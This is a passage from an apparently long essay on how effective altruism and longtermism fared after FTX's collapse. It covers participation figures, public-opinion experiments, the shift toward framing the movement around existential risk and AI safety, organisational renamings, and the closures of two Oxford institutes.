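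80,000 Hours was the main exception. One of its employees replied with figures showing that website visits, podcast listening and applications for career advice dipped in early 2023, but that its numbers looked much better overall than the rest. The anonymous writer agreed and amended the post. One possible reason for the stronger numbers is that 80,000 Hours advertised and had three full-time staff working on outreach, which the employee believed was more than any other EA organisation had.

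The employee thought that much of the supposed decline was just a return to the growth rates of earlier years. That is plausible for the Forum, which had been growing extremely fast, but it doesn't explain why the newsletter started to shrink after growing steadily for over two years. Another commenter noted that public interest in the risks of AI had surged in 2023, so even an EA organisation that stayed the same size was probably doing worse than expected.

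West was right about the public and the anonymous writer was right about the movement, because a movement this small grows through the few people already close to it. FTX can keep a student who has never heard of EA from joining by putting off the friend who would have invited them to a talk. In the follow-up survey, 31% of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15% had stopped promoting it for a time. With members this reluctant to recruit, participation would fall even if outsiders had no opinion of EA.

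### Other reasons for the decline

Some of the decline would have happened even if nobody had thought any worse of EA. Bankman-Fried's money had paid for much of the movement's activity, and it stopped when FTX collapsed. The newsletter figures can't separate the effect of lost funding from that of disillusionment, because they give only the net change in subscribers. Less money for outreach would mean fewer people joining, while disillusionment would also make more people leave.

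Publicity for MacAskill's book had also made interest in EA unusually high in late 2022. Monthly views of the movement's homepage rose from between 10,000 and 20,000 to about 50,000 in October 2022, just before the collapse, so interest would have fallen somewhat anyway. Visits to the page that introduces EA may already have been falling in early 2022, before the book briefly increased them. Giving What We Can held no pledge drive in January 2023, which explains some of that month's fall in new pledges, but they stayed low in the following months.

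Other scandals followed in early 2023. Nick Bostrom apologised for an old offensive email, reports emerged of sexual misconduct by a prominent member, and people argued about the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a historic house near Oxford, as a conference venue. These probably prolonged the decline, but they can't have started it, because the number of EA Funds donors was already below the previous year's level in December 2022.

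There is a more ordinary explanation for the decline in 2024. CEA acknowledged in *Stewardship* (2025) that it had "explicitly deprioritized trying to grow the EA community" that year while it worked on its own foundations. It then made growth a priority again, and in February 2026 it reported that engagement with its programmes had risen by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate declines in the previous two years. Attendance at its main conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943, and its newsletter had nearly 64,000 subscribers, but the number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by only 1%.

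CEA measured its own programmes against its own targets, and it had started spending much more on marketing, though from a low base. Still, it would have struggled to grow this quickly if FTX had permanently ruined EA's reputation among the people it recruits.

### Longtermism itself

None of the participation figures measures support for longtermism alone. A donor who stopped giving through EA Funds may have been supporting animal charities, and someone who cancelled the newsletter may never have had a view about the far future.

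In the December 2022 survey, the more strongly people favoured longtermist causes, such as AI risk and preventing pandemics, the less the crisis worried them and the less they wanted the community to change. People who favoured global poverty and mental health were more worried. Longtermists also trusted EA's main organisations more, which may be why they were less worried. There was no sign that FTX had shaken longtermists' confidence more than other people's.

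Rethink Priorities has also asked members whether they agree that, for anyone trying to do good, nothing matters more than how our actions affect the very distant future, a view close to strong longtermism. Elsey and Moss reported in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* that 46% of roughly 3,000 respondents agreed in late 2022 and 37% disagreed. Two years later, Pedersen and Moss found in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which had about 1,850 respondents, that average agreement was only about 0.1 lower on a five-point scale. Over the same period, members came to give AI risk higher priority. There was no mass change of mind among those who stayed in EA, but the 2022 survey ran during the collapse and so isn't a clean baseline, and the 2024 figure excludes anyone who gave up on longtermism and left.

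Some members had complaints about longtermism that were not about FTX. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with EA in the follow-up survey, 16% said a very important reason was that the movement focused too much on AI, existential risk or longtermism, and 13% gave FTX as a very important reason.

The best evidence on the public's views comes from three experiments that Rethink Priorities ran in 2024. The first tested moderate and more controversial descriptions of eight causes on about 1,400 American adults. Respondents generally preferred the moderate versions. The difference was large for factory farming, but pandemic preparedness did equally well when the description warned of the destruction of humanity.

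In the second experiment, Rethink Priorities split about 2,100 American adults into three groups and asked how much they liked nine ideas, including longtermism, effective altruism, existential risk reduction and "positive action", a vague phrase that served as a control. One group saw only the names, another saw only the descriptions, and the third saw both. Longtermism got the lowest ratings in all three groups. Adding a description made most of the other names more popular but did little for longtermism. When respondents had to pick the idea they liked least, they chose longtermism most often.

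In the third experiment, about 1,200 British adults rated seven ideas, each presented with a name and description. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction were rated highest, and longtermism was rated lowest by a wide margin. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would prefer effective giving, the second least popular idea, to longtermism. Younger people in both countries liked longtermism somewhat more than older people did, but still not much.

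This result doesn't establish that FTX made longtermism less popular. Nobody had run the same experiments before November 2022, so longtermism may have been just as unpopular then. A tarnished name alone also can't explain why people who saw only the description disliked the idea, since they never saw the word "longtermism". Few people seem to know the name anyway. In both rounds of Pulse, 5% of American adults claimed to have heard of longtermism, fewer than the 8% who claimed to have heard of globally neutral advocacy.

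The wording probably explains some of the dislike of longtermism. Respondents read that longtermists give moral priority to improving a future that may be "hundreds or thousands of years away". They read that global catastrophic risk reduction is a field that tries to prevent pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters. Most people already want to prevent a nuclear war, and that doesn't require a view on the distant future. Rethink Priorities called the experiments pilots and cautioned that longtermism might do better with a different description.

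In an earlier pilot, Rethink Priorities looked more closely at why people resist longtermism. *Longtermism summary*, an undated document signed "DM", describes how participants were shown a short argument for longtermism and another for putting people alive today first. On average, they supported the argument for people alive today. Their answers on longtermism centred on the midpoint of the scale, perhaps because they weren't sure what to make of it.

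The researchers also separated two attitudes that can turn someone against longtermism. One is that people alive now matter more than people who may exist later, and the other is that we can't do much about the distant future or would only make it worse. These are doubts about the first and third steps of MacAskill's argument. Each predicted whether people wanted the government to spend more on the long term. Defending the moral claim would therefore not be enough to persuade someone who thinks nobody can predict what will help.

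## The move to existential risk and AI safety, and two closures at Oxford

Before FTX failed, some effective altruists wanted to leave longtermism's moral claim out of introductions to their work. They argued that the disasters longtermists fear most could happen within decades, so people alive now have enough reason to prevent them.

### Extinction as a present danger

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had just started at Anthropic, based the case for working on existential risk on two factual claims (Nanda 2022, in *Post 45*). He claimed that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. At those minimum probabilities, with eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives from AI and 8 million from biological risks. Nanda did not consider himself a longtermist. He cared more about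 people alive today than about distant generations, and said this hardly affected what he should work on. Newcomers already had to accept one strange claim about the risk, and he saw no reason to add a second about moral philosophy. He advised simplifying the pitch to "holy shit, x-risk" (existential risk).

Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander complained in *“Long-termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that the word “long-termism” was spreading through EA's branding, including the Future Fund's, and rarely helped. He cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He thought this meant that anyone under about 50 might die from it, so it was inefficient to start by asking them to care about the year 30,000.

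Alexander also asked whether longtermists ever act differently from people who plan carefully for the next century. To find a case where they would, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and having a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only people alive now would value both options equally, since each does as much good on average as saving 100 million lives. A longtermist would choose the chance to prevent the war, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Alexander doubted that donors face choices like this in real life.

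But a large risk may also be very expensive to reduce. Commenters on Nanda's post, and on a later Forum post called *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important*, made some guesses about the price. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the guesses work out like this:

| Guess | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|
| $100 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points | $12,500 |
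| $10 billion lowers it by 0.1 points | $1,250 |
| $26 billion, the price of a second Manhattan Project, lowers it by 1 point | $325 |

One commenter put the cost of saving a life from malaria at about $4,500. On the first guess, preventing malaria costs less per life saved than preventing extinction, unless future people count. The commenter who made that guess included seven generations, which lowered the cost of preventing extinction to about $1,780 per life. On the other two guesses, preventing extinction costs less whether or not future people count. Someone who had worked on such estimates gave $9,000 per present life as an optimistic figure, and someone replying in the same thread admitted that all these calculations have to be "a little vibes-based".

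Nanda and Alexander were right that someone can take extinction seriously without being a longtermist. Whether that person should give to AI safety ahead of malaria nets depends on a number nobody can measure.

### Zabel's memo

Claire Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist part of EA, so her opinion on recruitment mattered more than most. In *EA and Longtermism*, Zabel (2023) wanted recruiters to talk more about existential risk and new technology, and less about EA and longtermism. She published it in June 2023 but wrote it in July 2022, four months before the collapse, as a memo for a retreat.

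Many of Zabel's colleagues had come to EA first, then to longtermism, then to existential risks. She suspected that if they woke up with no memory of this and learned that the risks were imminent, they would never choose that route for anyone else. She was thinking of people who agree with EA's ideas but then do something they find more exciting. She also thought the word "longtermism" was misleading, because it suggests sustainability and distant problems to people who are meant to worry about the next few years.

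Zabel wrote that over the previous decade AI had advanced, more credible people had made the case for worrying about it, and Covid had made engineered pandemics easier to imagine. When she published the memo, she added a note saying that AI progress now seemed to her a stronger consideration than all the rest. She wanted to move a medium-sized share of recruitment away from EA for a few years, without abolishing either label.

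One commenter agreed with most of this but objected anyway, because people who depend on EA's funders have an incentive not to object. The commenter argued that if EA had settled in the early 2010s on the simple pitch that good charities are very effective, and had stopped explaining how it compared causes, it might have taken much longer to notice AI. Nanda had raised the same worry about his own proposal.

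### What longtermism adds

MacAskill had answered Alexander's post around the time his own book came out. He was happy for people to promote both ideas and see which caught on, but he preferred longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. People who promote a means instead of a goal can lose control of the result. Someone who gives up beef for health reasons may eat more chicken, which doesn't help an animal campaigner. Similarly, someone who hears only that AI matters enormously may decide that the benefits outweigh a small risk and try to speed up AI development. And if AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might leave.

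He also mentioned earlier message tests by Rethink Priorities, in which a message about ensuring a good future for our children's children, and for their children, was among the three most popular. When people rated how much the government should prepare for about ten risks, AI came last. So before FTX failed, MacAskill had some reason to think that longtermism was the easier idea to promote. Longtermism came last in the 2024 tests, but those used different questions, so comparing the results doesn't show that its popularity fell.

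A year after the collapse, Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, objected to the growing use of the term "global catastrophic risks" because it covers worldwide disasters whether or not humanity would recover, which hides how much worse extinction is for a longtermist. Barnes used the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a disaster that kills 99% of the world's eight billion people and one that kills everyone. Counting only present people, the second is about 1% worse, because it kills 80 million more. If humanity would recover from the first, a longtermist must also count the loss of the eighty trillion future people in MacAskill's estimate, which makes the second roughly ten thousand times worse.

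Barnes thought it would also hide work unrelated to catastrophes, such as reforming institutions or turning a merely acceptable future into a very good one. Recruiting people for one reason while privately holding another also felt "somewhat deceptive".

One reply to that last complaint was that the older slogan, Nanda and Alexander's warning that AI might kill you and everyone you know, was the more misleading of the two. A strict longtermist cares far less about a disaster that kills nearly everyone but leaves enough survivors to rebuild than about extinction. This is a fair criticism of a longtermist who uses the slogan, but it doesn't apply to Nanda, who wrote that the collapse of civilisation would be bad enough for him.

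### New names

Barnes listed changes from the previous six months or so. Giving What We Can had named its new fund for reducing global catastrophic risks "Risk and Resilience", and the Longtermism Fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. Barnes guessed that worries about public relations accounted for almost all of the shift, and found it disorienting that a community which had celebrated longtermism in 2022 was dropping the word with so little explanation.

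The people responsible disagreed. A Giving What We Can researcher, who was personally sorry to see longtermism fade, replied that the organisation wanted a category that donors could support for different reasons, and that Zabel's post had helped to persuade it. Zabel pointed out that she had written her first draft before the scandal. Another commenter, who worked on AI safety but was not a longtermist, did not see why a name that included such people should count as public relations. David Moss of Rethink Priorities added that he knew of no research directly comparing the two approaches. The tests that found "global catastrophic risk reduction" far more popular than longtermism came the following year, so anyone who changed a name for publicity in 2023 did so without that evidence.

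Open Philanthropy's change mattered most, because it was now by far the largest funder in the field. In May 2023, Alexander Berger still wrote about a "Longtermism portfolio" in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Later that year, Open Philanthropy renamed the portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". Zabel's team dropped both effective altruism and longtermism from its name, which changed from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

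In a footnote to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that AI and biological risks "aren't only 'long-term' issues" and could threaten many people soon. That is Nanda's argument, and it may well be the true reason. But the main text also sets out a plan to seek "a little more independence" from the EA community and brand, which Open Philanthropy could not control and did not want to control. Berger also regretted not objecting to the grant for Wytham Abbey, which critics had turned into a symbol of EA's hypocrisy. Open Philanthropy had agreed to the purchase when FTX's promises made money look plentiful, and it had since asked the owners to sell.

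In the spring of 2025, 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation founded by MacAskill and Todd, made a larger change. It announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its new effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but now it would do little or no research on careers in other fields and less to build the EA community. Its main reasons were that AGI might arrive within a decade and that there was still time to influence the laws and norms around it.

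80,000 Hours was firm that its values had not changed. It still described them as deeply informed by EA, but it listed concern for future generations among its "more niche ideas", useful in certain areas of work. In early 2026 it also softened the announcement's original forecast of AGI by 2030, saying that AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributed the change mainly to its work with new donors. Outsiders still took it for the private office of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had supplied nearly all of its money, and often confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" had also referred partly to its practice of publishing notes from almost every conversation with an expert, which it had given up as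 it grew. The explanation doesn't mention FTX, EA or longtermism. The omission proves little, because an organisation trying to attract donors would have little reason to bring up a scandal, and it was in fact working with new donors. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it directed over $100 million from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025.

### FTX and ChatGPT

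OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Comparing EA before and after November 2022 therefore can't separate the effects of the two events.

Nanda, Alexander and Zabel had all made the case for talking about risk instead of longtermism by July 2022, when Bankman-Fried was still EA's great success and hardly anyone outside the field had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. So neither FTX's collapse nor ChatGPT's release produced the argument. ChatGPT made it much easier to accept, because recruiters no longer had to persuade people that powerful AI was possible. This explanation also fits what Zabel and 80,000 Hours wrote about their own reasons.

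FTX better explains why organisations distanced themselves from EA, since a chatbot would give a funder no reason to want independence from a community it had funded. FTX could also explain why so few people publicly defended the word "longtermism" when it began to fall out of use, though this effect would be hard to distinguish from a loss of interest.

Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy, the other large longtermist donor, had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to reducing catastrophic risks. Berger later said that it had predicted this "very wrongly". Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy expected the field to receive less than half as much money. It generally assumes that halving a field's funding doubles the good that an extra dollar can do there, because better projects are left without money. The collapse was therefore a reason for Open Philanthropy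 to give more, and it planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find enough good grants. It also kept the stricter standard for grants that it had adopted after the collapse, to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some grants from the FTX years.

As governments began to discuss the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, some critics suggested that Open Philanthropy had too much influence on the debate. Berger thought the questions were reasonable and wanted more funders to join in, but he pointed out that Open Philanthropy's grantees disagreed with one another. It had funded researchers who found that AI could help untrained people develop pathogens, and also the think tank RAND, which found that models at the time did not increase the risk of a biological attack.

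The scandal was still part of the argument about labels in 2025, when people close to the movement often called themselves merely "EA adjacent". Nanda (2025), in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, refused to do so. He called FTX a good reminder not to do evil things for clever altruistic reasons, but saw no connection between the fraud and the idea of looking for the most effective ways to do good. He had rejected longtermism before the collapse and still called himself an "effective altruist" after it.

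### The Future of Humanity Institute

Two Oxford institutes that had done much of the academic work behind longtermism closed after FTX failed, but that doesn't mean the scandal caused both closures.

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, and it did more than any other institution to make existential risk a subject of research. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that on 16 April 2024 a landing page with a four-paragraph statement replaced FHI's website. FHI blamed its closure on "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. From 2020, the faculty had stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

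The freeze on fundraising and hiring at FHI began about two years before the Future Fund existed. In 2022, while Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to longtermist projects, FHI was not allowed to raise money. Because it could not replace staff who left, it would have shrunk whatever happened to its reputation.

Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg both blamed the administration. In the institute's final report, Sandberg described a "gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", and Bostrom called the closure a "death by bureaucracy" in a statement reported by the Oxford Times. Bostrom said that most of the researchers were by then not philosophers but came under pressure to conform to a philosophy faculty. Sandberg also acknowledged serious mistakes by FHI, and misunderstandings that multiply when two communities communicate too differently. Oxford said only that the decision had been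 difficult, that it was grateful to the researchers and that it expected work on the subject to continue elsewhere in the university, so the detailed accounts all come from FHI's side.

Another scandal came in between, in January 2023, when Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to a mailing list in the 1990s. In it he had claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and had used a racist slur. Many readers found the apology inadequate, partly because he did not clearly reject the claim about intelligence. The email became public far too late to have caused the freeze. Both the email and FTX could have made the faculty less willing to rescue FHI in late 2023, but that is speculation. The email seems the more likely influence, since the institute's own director had written it.

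### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. It brought philosophers and economists together to study how to do the most good and published Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism. It also ran 20 academic workshops, a summer fellowship and a programme that prepared young economists for doctoral study.

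The reason GPI closed is harder to establish, but a sudden loss of FTX money is an unlikely cause. Open Philanthropy, which had supported GPI in August 2022, gave it another £2,065,000 for running costs, apparently in February 2023, and later recommended two more grants worth £2,395,000 in total. GPI stayed open for more than two and a half years after FTX collapsed. Funding may have become a problem later, or Oxford or the institute's own staff may have had other reasons to close it.

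Research on longtermism continued after the institutes closed. In 2025, Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection of older and new papers edited by Greaves and the philosophers Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. One essay is about why people who reject adding up consequences might still want to prevent technological catastrophes. In another, Amanda Askell and Sven Neth consider whether longtermists should often act much like everyone else because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict.

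*Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, partly a response to this book, called the collection "just fine" but expressed a preference for essays on a specific problem, such as the governance of space, over more debate about whether longtermism is true. One reply objected that Open Philanthropy's work on AI safety and biosecurity would be hard to explain without earlier writing about longtermism. Another predicted that governments would eventually take up the cheap ways of preventing extinction, leaving longtermists with the projects that only they care about.

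MacAskill has moved towards those projects. At Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very capable AI, he published the essay series *Better Futures* in 2025. He argues that avoiding extinction is only part of the task, because a civilisation that survives could still fall far short of what it might have been. Even the author who wanted less talk of longtermism thought this kind of work probably does need it.
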